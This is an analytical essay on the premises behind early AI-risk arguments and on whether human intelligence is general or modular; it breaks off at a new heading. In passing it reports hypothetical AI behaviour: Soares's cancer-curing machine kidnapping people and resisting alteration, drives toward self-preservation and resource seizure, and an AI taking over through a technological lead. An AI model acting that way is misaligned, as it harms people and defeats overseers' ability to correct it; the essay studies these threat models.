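# Evolution and General Intelligence as Premises in Early Arguments for AI Risk

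## The early arguments and the premises they share

Alignment risk is the danger that an advanced AI system will pursue goals its makers did not intend, and will do so well enough that people can neither stop it nor repair the damage. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what its operator wants and the operator is at fault. It also differs from ordinary software failure, in which a program does its job badly, because a misaligned system could be very good at doing something nobody wanted.

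The early arguments for taking AI risk seriously were made before there were any systems on which to test them. Early writers could not point to a powerful machine with bad goals, so they reasoned from what they took to be general facts about minds: that humans have an unusually flexible kind of intelligence, that evolution produced it in a short time, that physics does not limit intelligence to the human level, and that intelligence gave one species of ape control over all the others. The argument depends heavily on some of these claims and surprisingly little on others, but it is easy to lose track of which because most writers ran several of them together.

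Worry about intelligent machines predates the argument for AI risk. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people could keep it subservient by turning off the power now and then, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing's concern here is more about humanity's rank than its survival, and the warning includes no explanation of how machines would get so far ahead.

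### Good's argument of 1965

The account came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass the cleverest person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
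4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and the sequence would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". The term still has roughly the same meaning, which is rapid growth in capability that comes from machines improving the design of machines.

The argument is general because the word "all" appears in its definition of the machine, and no step says that human beings possess a single general ability. Even if the human mind were a collection of several hundred unrelated skills, a machine that beat people at every one of them would still beat them at designing machines, and the argument would still hold. Step 2 would also be just as true whether people had acquired their skills over a million years or a billion, so the argument doesn't depend on the history of the human mind.

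The argument does need some reason to think that someone can build the first such machine. Good's reasons were mostly neurological. He expected the machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, and he offered a theory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, of how groups of neurons might work together. None of his section headings, which run from information retrieval to the "economy of meaning", concerns evolution.

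Good's 1965 argument does not depend on evolution, but he had used evolution in an argument three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to the baby would cost many times more, but getting from the baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. One could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it for a better design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

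It is also hardly a warning, since Good opens by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He raises the danger in a proviso, writing that the machine will be the last invention people need make if it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge kept that proviso when he quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), and complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. In two of the best-known later treatments, the philosopher David Chalmers and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California) quote the same passage but stop just before the proviso.

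### What an explosion requires

I. J. Good thought that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the reasoning with numbered premises and identified the assumption it depends on. He distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than any human), and AI++ (at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). He then argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

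The last of these moves, Good's, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor δ times as capable as itself, capability grows by a factor of δⁿ after n generations. With δ at 1.1, a gain of 10% each time, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, which might be quick if the designers run on fast hardware. Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain is then about 21%, however long the process runs, so there is no explosion even though the first machine surpasses its makers.

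Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the same question in terms borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran with k at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number is when an intelligent system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. If k is below one, the process fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, the process resembles the world economy, which has grown steadily for a long time without exploding. An explosion requires k to be well above one. Yudkowsky thinks the record of human evolution favours the high figure, because later gains in our ancestors' brainpower do not seem to have required increasingly long periods of selection. Yudkowsky thus uses evolution to estimate how fast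 intelligence would grow after the first machine was built, whereas Good had used it in 1962 to estimate how hard that machine would be to build.

### The four claims of Soares

By 2015 the argument had a longer opening, most of it about people. In *Four Background Claims* (2015), Nate Soares of MIRI set out the premises behind the institute's work and gave a rival view, a short reply and a reason why it matters for each one.

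Soares begins with the claim that humans have a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals across diverse domains. This report uses "general intelligence" to mean that ability, including in domains that are new. (It does not mean psychologists' g factor, a statistical factor that summarises the tendency of people who score well on one mental test to score well on others.) The economist Robin Hanson has defended versions of the rival view, that people have a collection of mental modules, each of which handles one kind of problem, such as recognising faces. If that view is right, computers will keep improving at tasks such as chess and driving but will never become generally intelligent, because there is no general ability to acquire. Soares finds this implausible because people readily master fields that were utterly foreign to their ancestors. He says that the general ability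 presumably comprises several faculties and their interactions, so his position is closer to a moderate version of the modular view than his opening claim suggests.

Soares gives two reasons why the claim matters. The first is that humans came to dominate other species because they were more intelligent, not because they were stronger or more agile. The second is that if some key part of this intelligence evolved in the few million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, a relatively short list of insights might allow engineers to build it. Each reason is a separate premise that doesn't follow from the claim, since a general ability could exist without conferring great dominance and could have taken half a billion years to evolve.

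Soares next claims that AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans. He argues that they could reach the human level because brains are physical systems, so a computer could in principle reproduce what they do. He answers the objection that the algorithms may be too complex for people to work out for centuries by pointing out that the genus *Homo* is only 2.8 million years old. He then argues that AI could surpass humans. It would be surprising if evolution had made perfect reasoners, he writes, for the same reason that it would be surprising if aeroplanes could not outfly birds, and physics seems to allow a simulated brain that runs at thousands of times the normal speed. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) had made the same point in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describing humans as the first and "possibly dumbest" species capable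 of producing a technological civilisation.

The next claim is that if people create highly intelligent AI systems, the decisions of those systems will shape the future. The opponent objects that no single machine could out-compete humanity as a whole, and that machines would have to work with people and join their economy. Soares partly agrees. A system with the goal of collecting stamps would probably start by earning money to buy them. But an agent has reason to trade only while trading brings in more than taking the resources would, and a system with a large enough technological lead could gain more by taking them. He says the most uncertain matter on the list is whether any system could get such a lead. His evidence that one could is that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals, and that humans coordinate slowly compared with what distributed software could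 achieve.

The last claim is that highly intelligent AI systems will not be beneficial by default. Soares's imagined critic points out that humans have grown more peaceful as they have grown smarter, and expects machines to work out what people value and act on it. Soares agrees that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand human intentions, but argues that this would not make it act on them. His example is a machine whose goal is a future without cancer. It might find that the shortest path involves kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tries to alter it, since alteration would slow the cure. It also would not rewrite its goal into something kinder, because it would judge the change by whether it helps to cure cancer. Soares writes throughout about programming goals into a machine, and his reply is most convincing for systems built that way. He relies heavily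 on evolution to support his first two claims but does not use it here.

### Yudkowsky's four theses

Three of Soares's claims are about capability and one is about goals. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had summarised the same debate in four theses, one about capability and three about goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficient optimisation across many domains. According to his capability thesis, the intelligence explosion thesis, a self-improving AI could grow in capability on a timescale that seems fast to humans, so plans to react to it, restrain it or punish it will probably fail in the long run.

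The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and pictured intelligence and goals as two axes along which artificial minds can vary freely. The standard example is a machine that wants only paperclips. To argue that such a machine is possible, Yudkowsky describes how one could be built. A system that can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips would result from each available action is connected to something that carries out the action with the highest number. Improving the system's answers makes the paperclip-maker more powerful but never gives it a reason to want anything else.

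Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources, self-preservation and greater capability. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) gives the example that someone who wants to build a galaxy full of happy beings will need matter and energy, and so will someone who wants to fill it with paperclips. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who described such tendencies in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008) as "drives" that will be present in advanced systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom restated the idea for agents with a wide range of final goals, provided they are intelligent enough to see what would serve those goals. On this account, a machine could destroy people without hostility, because it had another use for the resources they live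 on.

The remaining thesis is the complexity of value. Yudkowsky holds that human values take a great deal of information to specify, and that no short instruction such as "make humans happy" captures them. MIRI's list adds a fifth thesis, the fragility of value. According to this thesis, getting a goal system 90% right does not necessarily secure 90% of the value, much as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to the intended person.

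Complexity of value matters more to the argument than its place in popular summaries suggests. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. It implies that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals or excellent ones, and MIRI relies on the second possibility when it argues that a "Friendly AI" is feasible. Concluding that AI systems will have bad goals by default requires a further claim about how they acquire goals. If good goals are a small and intricate target, as the complexity and fragility of value suggest, a process that does not aim at them carefully will miss. How far that holds depends on the process, because a goal drawn at random would almost certainly miss, but developers do not draw goals at random.

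### Five premises and what each supports

Neither list keeps its premises fully apart. Soares folds two extra claims into his first, and Yudkowsky's theses take the existence of a capable machine for granted. Five premises cover the ground more cleanly:

- the generality premise: humans have a general ability and not only a collection of special-purpose skills;
- the short-path premise: evolution moved from ape-level to human minds quickly, so the step should not be hard for engineers;
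- the headroom premise: minds far more capable than human minds are possible;
- the power premise: greater intelligence gives greater control over the future, as it did for humans over other species;
- the goals premise: a highly intelligent system will not have good goals by default.

Some of the early arguments are about whether anyone can build a machine with general intelligence. Others are about how fast such a machine would arrive or improve, how large its impact would be, or whether that impact would be harmful.

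| Premise | Evidence its authors offered | Conclusion it supports | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | People master fields that were foreign to their ancestors (Soares) | Feasibility of a single system that is useful almost everywhere | Machines may still overtake people one field at a time, and an explosion could still start from one skill, such as programming (Chalmers) |
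| Short path | A few million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees (Soares); a million years in human form out of billions (Good) | Feasibility, and speed of arrival | Human-level machines remain possible, but the argument loses its main reason for thinking them easy |
| Headroom | Aeroplanes outfly birds, and physics seems to allow much faster brains (Soares); humans were merely the first technological species (Yudkowsky and colleagues) | Speed of improvement, and scale of impact | Machines level off near the best human minds, and any threat has to come from their number or their low cost |
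| Power | Human dominance over other species (Soares, Vinge); the record of technologically superior groups (Soares) | Scale of impact | A machine with bad goals does limited harm, and people can correct it |
| Goals | Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the complexity of value (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | Danger | AI may still transform the world, but the remaining risks are misuse, accident and disruption |

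The generality premise alone does not imply danger. A machine as versatile as a person but no more capable would be about as threatening as another person. A machine far more capable than anyone could be well disposed toward people, which is the outcome Good hoped for. When Soares explains why superhuman machines matter, he first discusses how much good they could do.

The premises also differ in how easily an author can replace them. Feasibility has several independent supports. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. This argument doesn't depend on how long the brain took to evolve or on whether it contains one general ability or many special ones. So a critic who refutes the short-path premise shows that AI may arrive later, possibly much later, but not that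 it would be safe. The headroom and power premises matter more to the case for catastrophe, since without them a badly directed machine would cause harm only on a familiar scale. Refuting the goals premise defeats the argument about alignment, regardless of what is true about human minds.

The best-known authors relied on different combinations of the five premises. Vinge used headroom and power. He expected trends in computer hardware to bring superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, held that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees, and named extinction as one possible result. Omohundro relied almost entirely on the goals premise, arguing that even a system with harmless goals will behave harmfully unless its designers take care. Chalmers used evolution to support feasibility and needed headroom for the intelligence explosion.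 His evolutionary argument is that a process without foresight produced human intelligence, which would hold even if the process had been slow. He left open whether the outcome would be good or bad. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier literature, relies mainly on headroom, power and goals. Bostrom says in the preface that no part of the argument requires a big breakthrough in AI to be close.

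## The case that humans have one widely applicable ability

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can do the other's work, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky uses this comparison to show what separates human thought from that of other animals. The claim is modest, since someone can accept it without any view about how the engineer's mind works, or whether the same part of it understands both hives and dams. People who hold the generality premise often mean something stronger, that a single ability lies behind most of what humans have learned to do. There is very good evidence for the modest claim but mixed evidence for the stronger one.

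### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky builds his definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", in three steps, beginning with the last word.

Optimization is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do this on a chessboard. It steered games towards positions that counted as wins while Kasparov tried to steer them elsewhere. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a way to put a number on such steering. Count all the possible outcomes, count how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and compare the two:

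optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation power, and one that hits a one-in-a-trillion target about 40. Calculating this figure requires knowing what the agent prefers and how likely each outcome would be if nothing were steering. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate it for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal standard.

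Readers soon found gaps in the essay. One pointed out that climbing a single hill and finding the highest peak in a whole range can score the same number of bits if the landscapes are the same size, although the second task seems to require a more powerful searcher. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of reaching it. Another reader asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also lets people bring about unlikely outcomes. This objection is harder to dismiss, and it is one reason the definition needs its other two parts.

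The second step concerns breadth across domains, which the example of bees and beavers illustrates. Deep Blue could play chess about as well as any human alive, but it could do nothing else, whereas people work in many fields and learn new ones.

The third step adds economy to the definition of intelligence. Without it, natural selection would count as highly intelligent, because it has produced good solutions to problems as different as flight and digestion. Yudkowsky accepts that selection is a powerful optimiser across domains, but human engineering is faster and uses far less computation per solution. He suspects this is because people can reason about a whole class of designs at once, but he treats that as a hypothesis about human intelligence, not part of the definition.

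All three parts describe performance. A mind made of several hundred separate skills would satisfy the definition if the skills covered enough domains and used few enough resources, so the definition can't show that humans have a single general ability. Yudkowsky does not claim that it can. He compares the situation to that of early scientists asking why fire is hot, who would have done better to define fire as the bright orange stuff coming off the sticks than as the release of phlogiston (a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off), because the second definition assumes an answer. He says that for discussing an intelligence explosion, it may be enough to describe intelligence as whatever comes out of brains that can play chess, price bonds and work out gravity from lights in the sky.

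### Legg and Hutter's measure

Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) draws on a catalogue of 71 definitions compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg. Yudkowsky objects that the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists are black boxes with human parts inside. He prefers some of the 18 from AI researchers. One of these, by Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter, is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It includes breadth but not economy, whereas the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition mentions the best use of limited resources but not breadth.

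Legg and Hutter also turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total in any one environment never exceeds 1.
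- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 4 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. A generalist that collects half of the available reward in each would score about 0.109. A specialist that collects all the reward in the second environment and none elsewhere would score only about 0.063, but a specialist in the first would score 0.125, more than the generalist. Breadth raises an agent's score, but skill in a few very simple environments can raise it more.

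The formula defines precisely what it would mean for one agent to be more general than another, without referring to humans. But it sets no limit on computation, so the top scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no physical computer could run. No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate a score exactly, and K also depends on the programming language used for the simulations. The weights have no particular connection with the environments people live in. The score also depends only on what the agent does, so two agents that behave identically get the same score even if one uses a single method throughout and the other has a vast store of special-purpose tricks.

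Legg and Hutter's measure, like Yudkowsky's definition, treats generality as a matter of degree and gives no reason to think that human generality comes from one source. Evidence for a single source has to come from what people can do.

### The argument from unfamiliar domains

Soares's reply to the "disparate modules" hypothesis, as he calls the rival view, rests on human success in unfamiliar domains, meaning fields of activity for which natural selection did not prepare human ancestors. He gives it one sentence. Written out in full, the argument is:

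1. Natural selection builds a mental module for a task only if doing the task well helped ancestors to leave descendants over many generations.
2. Nobody did calculus or programmed a computer until very recently, so selection cannot have built a module for either.
3. Humans master both.
4. So humans have some ability that reaches beyond the tasks for which selection shaped it.

To get from there to the strong form of the generality premise takes one more step:

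5. The same ability is at work in each unfamiliar domain.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Calculus is about 350 years old, or a dozen or so generations, and programming is younger still. The best attempt to find recent selection for modern skills is probably by the economic historian Gregory Clark, whose work Yudkowsky discusses. Clark used demographic data on British merchants and shopkeepers to argue that conscientious people were getting richer and having more children, and that genetic change may therefore have helped cause the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thinks this is at most a small caveat. Even if Clark is right, selection would have made an existing trait more common, not created a new mechanism for doing integrals.

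Step 3 needs more care because humans vary a lot. Yudkowsky himself says that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and that some probably could not understand it at all. Those who succeed usually have years of teaching and a notation that took centuries to develop. Theories that explain human success by accumulated culture start from this fact. It doesn't make step 3 false, but it does mean that mastery is something some individuals achieve through training, not an automatic ability of the species.

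A critic could also object that the usual examples are a biased sample. People invented chess, algebraic notation and programming languages, and they kept the versions that human minds could handle. Processors run machine code, but few programmers write it, because others have built languages that are easier to read. If there are fields for which people have no aptitude, few of them will have become school subjects, so a list of subjects people have mastered will make human ability look more general than it is.

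This objection has some force, but it can't explain success in fields that nobody designed. People have made great progress in understanding the orbits of the planets and the structure of matter, neither of which was arranged for human convenience. Yudkowsky mentions protein folding, the problem of predicting the shape that a chain of amino acids will take. In 2013, he wrote that the best available method was in some cases guesswork by crowds of people, as in the Foldit project. This online game presents proteins as three-dimensional puzzles, so players could apply their sense of space to molecules that no ancestor had seen.

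### Reading and the reuse of old circuits

Foldit raises a problem for step 5. If people can master a new field by turning it into something their brains already have machinery for, they might succeed in many fields by using different machinery each time.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has proposed an account of this kind for reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so selection can't have produced a reading module. Yet skilled readers of very different scripts rely on nearly the same small region in the left half of the brain's visual system. Dehaene argues that this region already helped to recognise objects by their shapes and is well connected to areas that handle language. Learning to read retrains it. The inventors and users of scripts also settled on shapes that the region can easily distinguish. He calls the process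 "neuronal recycling" and has proposed a similar account of arithmetic, which he thinks reuses circuits for number and space.

Reading meets all the conditions of the argument from unfamiliar domains, but recognising letters does not require an all-purpose mechanism. A fairly specialised circuit recognises them, because the new task is close enough to its old one. Step 4 still holds, because the circuit does reach beyond the task for which selection shaped it, but biological traits commonly have uses they were not selected for. Step 5 does not follow, because no single example rules out the possibility that each unfamiliar skill depends on a different old circuit that happened to be suitable.

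The account also leaves a role for a general ability. Somebody had to see that marks could stand for speech, and a child learning to read has to pay attention to the right things, remember instructions and connect what she sees with words she knows. Chimpanzees also have visual areas that recognise objects, but they don't learn to read books. The range of human skills is harder to explain than any single skill. People have put old circuits to new uses in music, law, navigation, chemistry and thousands of other pursuits. Two or three cases could be luck, but this many suggests that humans have some shared way of doing it. That shared way could be quite modest, perhaps consisting mainly of language, working memory and control over attention.

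Recycling therefore weakens the inference from any one skill to a general ability much more than it weakens the inference from the whole range of skills. It also implies that people should be good at new tasks that resemble old ones and bad at those that don't, even if they are simple for a machine.

### Chess and multiplication

Yudkowsky discusses two tasks that fit this prediction well, though he raises them to argue that human brains use their computing power inefficiently. One is mental arithmetic. On a crude estimate, he says, a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, yet most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The method taught in schools requires only nine single-digit multiplications and some addition.

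The other is chess, which is just as recent in evolutionary terms and looks much harder. Yudkowsky observes that Kasparov played competitively against Deep Blue while examining two moves per second, compared with the machine's "two billion". The match results support his claim that the play was competitive. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, Kasparov won in 1996 by four games to two and lost the 1997 rematch by only 3.5 to 2.5.

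Yudkowsky's figure for Deep Blue's speed is about ten times too high. IBM gives the speed as 200 million positions per second. The American Physical Society gives the same number, and puts Kasparov at about three positions per second. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Deep Blue had 480 of them, so even if every chip had run at full speed all the time, the total would not have exceeded 1.2 billion.

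| | Positions per second, Deep Blue | Positions per second, Kasparov | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2 billion | 2 | 1 billion to 1 |
| IBM's speed, with Yudkowsky's figure for Kasparov | 200 million | 2 | 100 million to 1 |
| APS | 200 million | about 3 | about 67 million to 1 |

The correction makes little difference to the point. A player who examines one position for every 67 million his opponent examines, and still takes the match to the last game, is very good at choosing which ones to examine.

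Although Kasparov was extremely efficient with positions, he was not efficient with computation. Yudkowsky notes that a later program, Deep Rybka 3.0, played far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, Kasparov had more than three million times as much computing power and played worse. The estimate for the brain is very rough, and an operation in a neuron isn't the same as one in a processor, but a gap that large leaves a lot of room for error. Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion and adds that this is to be expected, because natural selection did not spend aeons shaping Kasparov's genes for chess.

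Yudkowsky explains the difference between chess and multiplication much as Dehaene explains reading. He argues that Kasparov could use his visual cortex and other large areas of his brain for chess, which involves recognising patterns and forming plans, but that these areas are almost no help with multiplication. Elsewhere in the same paper, he finds it extraordinary that people play chess with visual systems that evolved to pick out tigers on the savanna. One of the strongest defenders of the generality premise therefore explains the range of human abilities largely by the reuse of older, more specialised brain systems.

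People perform worst at multiplication of all the tasks compared. They find it much harder than chess, although it ought to be easier if humans had a single all-purpose reasoner that worked equally well on everything. Nobody should hold the premise in that form. But people who can't multiply in their heads can learn to do it on paper, and some went on to build calculators. They noticed what their brains did badly and found a way round it, which is difficult to credit to a module for any particular task. This is probably the best evidence in the comparison for a general ability.

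### One ability or several faculties

The reply from unfamiliar domains therefore works against the strict modular view, in which people can do only what they have a dedicated module for, but not against a view in which people combine and reuse their modules. Hanson need not hold the strict view.

Soares of MIRI already accepts that general intelligence may involve several faculties, and denies that it is an "irreducible occult property". This does very little to weaken his argument, because his claim is that the faculties together make people much more versatile than chimpanzees. A car's engine, steering and brakes are also separate systems, but together they let it go almost anywhere there is a road.

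The allowance also helps him with the short-path premise. To support that premise, he says that the building blocks of general intelligence must already have been present in chimpanzees, and probably in the mouse-sized common ancestor of humans and dolphins. If general intelligence consists mostly of old faculties with a few late additions or improvements, evolution had much less to change in a few million years than if general intelligence were one indivisible thing that other animals lacked.

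Soares recommends a paper on a related question. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, by Anna Salamon and colleagues, asks whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or have to be a conglomerate of special-case solutions. They argue that the answer bears on whether human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough or from the gradual accumulation of tricks. A mind made of special-case solutions could still be very general in what it does, so evidence that humans can learn almost anything is not evidence that the underlying method is simple. Generality and simplicity are easy to confuse because the phrase "general intelligence" suggests both a wide range of uses and a single principle.

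### Why "more general" is safer than "general"

Yudkowsky is wary of the word "general" for a different reason. He thinks "general intelligence" suggests that humans have reached some kind of limit, so he usually prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees.

He takes the opposing idea from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder*. According to the novel's "General Intelligence Theorem", a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences, only human-level minds on fast computers. The idea resembles the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, which implies that a very simple machine can carry out any computation that a more elaborate one can, given enough time and memory. People can follow the rules of such a machine with pencil and paper, so it might seem that a human could,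 in principle, do anything that any other mind could.

Yudkowsky answers that this sets the bar far too low. Suppose that someone who can't understand linear algebra is immortal, never gets bored and has an endless paper tape. She could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, and the simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but she still would not, because her own brain would contain nothing suitable for thinking about it. An immortal mouse would pass the same test, and nobody concludes that mice have general intelligence. In practice, a mind needs to represent a problem in a form it can work with. Chimpanzees apparently can't do this for the number thirty-seven, and some humans can't do it for linear algebra. A mind that could write new representations for itself for each new kind of problem would be more general than any human. Yudkowsky concludes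 that if there is a threshold of true generality, humans are below it.

He acknowledges, on the other side, that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within human powers of abstraction. He doesn't regard this as strong evidence, and it would be odd to do so, since people are unlikely to imagine technologies that no human could grasp.

The comparative wording keeps almost everything the argument for AI risk needs. If humans are only more general than chimpanzees, a machine could be more general than humans in the same way. The comparative wording also fits the unevenness in the chess and multiplication cases, which would be a problem for the claim that human intelligence is general without qualification.

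### Why the g factor is a different claim

The generality premise is about an ability that nearly all people share and chimpanzees lack. Intelligence test results don't support it, because the g factor, though often called general intelligence, describes differences between people. It only summarises how their scores on different tests correlate.

A g factor and general intelligence could each exist without the other. If people all had identical brains and could each learn calculus, law and the violin, they would all have general intelligence, but there would be no lasting differences between them for a g factor to summarise. Conversely, a species of bird might be able only to sing, build nests and navigate. If well-fed birds did all three better than hungry ones, their scores would rise and fall together and a statistician would find a general factor, even though none of the birds could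 learn a fourth skill. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related point about people in 1916. If each test draws on a different sample of many small, independent abilities, the samples will overlap, and the scores will correlate even though no single ability lies behind them all.

The difference matters when people use test scores to draw conclusions about how humans evolved. Yudkowsky notes that brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, but he concludes little from this because childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites might affect both. He also thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms rather than its size. Improvements that every human inherits would hardly show up in comparisons between humans.

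Proof that g is real would therefore support the generality premise only slightly, and proof that it is a statistical artefact would not weaken the premise. Recent studies that look for a general factor in the scores of AI systems have the same limitation, because they measure how systems differ from one another, not how well any one system can perform in a new domain.

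## The case that human abilities are specialised

Critics who deny that human intelligence is general make three different claims. Evolutionary psychologists argue that the brain contains many mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve one kind of problem. Robin Hanson argues that capability comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge and tools, so no single clever design matters very much. Some machine-learning researchers argue that no system can be good at every possible problem, and that people are good at fewer problems than they imagine. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and they count against different parts of the argument for AI risk.

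### A mind with hundreds of parts

The best-known account of the modular mind comes from the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), they distinguish two things that people call intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems. For example, a desert ant can wander far in search of food, over ground with few landmarks, and return home in a straight line because its nervous system adds up the distances and directions it has travelled. A male mouse often kills pups that are not his, but his first mating starts a timer in his brain that ends the killing a few days before his own young could be born. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, which the ant's navigation system and the mouse's timer both lack.

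Cosmides and Tooby hold that the human mind contains many dedicated programs, including ones for friendship, incest avoidance, coalitions, status, number, mating, language, landscape preference and "hundreds of other functions". They disagree with social scientists who picture the mind as a blank slate with a few all-purpose procedures, so that the same machinery learns a language, recognises an insult and chooses a friend. Those social scientists reasoned that people can do so many different things only because evolution removed their instincts. Cosmides and Tooby reply that instincts need not make a mind less flexible, because a system with more dedicated programs can solve a wider range of problems, much as adding a tool makes a toolbox more useful.

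This is a good reply to the blank slate, but it barely weakens the generality premise. Cosmides and Tooby's first conclusion is that humans have improvisational intelligence, and they believe human intelligence has no precedent among animals. They therefore accept the modest form of the premise, that people can handle problems evolution did not prepare them for, and deny only that a general-purpose mechanism is responsible.

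If selection builds complex mechanisms only for conditions that recur over many generations, as they argue, it is hard to see how selection could have produced an ability to exploit whatever is unusual about a situation.

Cosmides and Tooby tentatively suggest that evolution bundled together an increasing number of specialised programs and embedded them in an architecture with a "scope syntax", a set of mechanisms that control how temporary or local information interacts with everything else in the mind. For example, a hunter who hears that a river is low this week should use that fact to plan tomorrow's route without concluding that rivers are always low. These mechanisms let an animal act on facts that hold only here, only today or only if a certain neighbour is telling the truth, when it would otherwise be safer relying on what is always true.

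The psychologist Kenneth Koenigshofer thinks the puzzle arises from looking at new problems too superficially. In *General Intelligence* (2017), he points out that a problem's details may be new while its abstract structure is very old. A flood, a fire and a strange illness have little in common on the surface, but in each case it helps to work out what caused what. Similarity, covariation and causality appear in nearly every problem that any ancestor faced, so mechanisms for handling them had plenty of time to evolve. On his account, general intelligence emerges from these mechanisms, which are specialised for relations found everywhere.

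Koenigshofer presents this as an alternative to the view that general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty. Satoshi Kanazawa, who defends that view, says general intelligence could have evolved as a module for new problems if they arose often enough. Koenigshofer calls this a contradiction, since anything that happens often enough is recurrent. The disagreement seems to be partly about words. Immune systems can fight germs that no ancestor met because new germs kept appearing, and Kanazawa could say the same about new problems. Koenigshofer's more useful point is that selection needs something common to all the cases, and he makes a reasonable suggestion about what it was.

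His suggestion also weakens the word "specialised". A mechanism specialised for cause and effect will be useful in chemistry, law and plumbing, and it comes close to the single ability that the strong form of the generality premise requires. The disagreement between Koenigshofer and the many-module view therefore matters most to engineers. They may have a fairly short list of things to reproduce if human versatility depends on a handful of mechanisms for abstract relations, but a long one if it depends on hundreds of programs and an elaborate system for managing them. Cosmides and Tooby expect a long list, and they reject the traditional belief that improvisational intelligence is easy to design and might soon appear in machines.

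### Hanson's thousands of small insights

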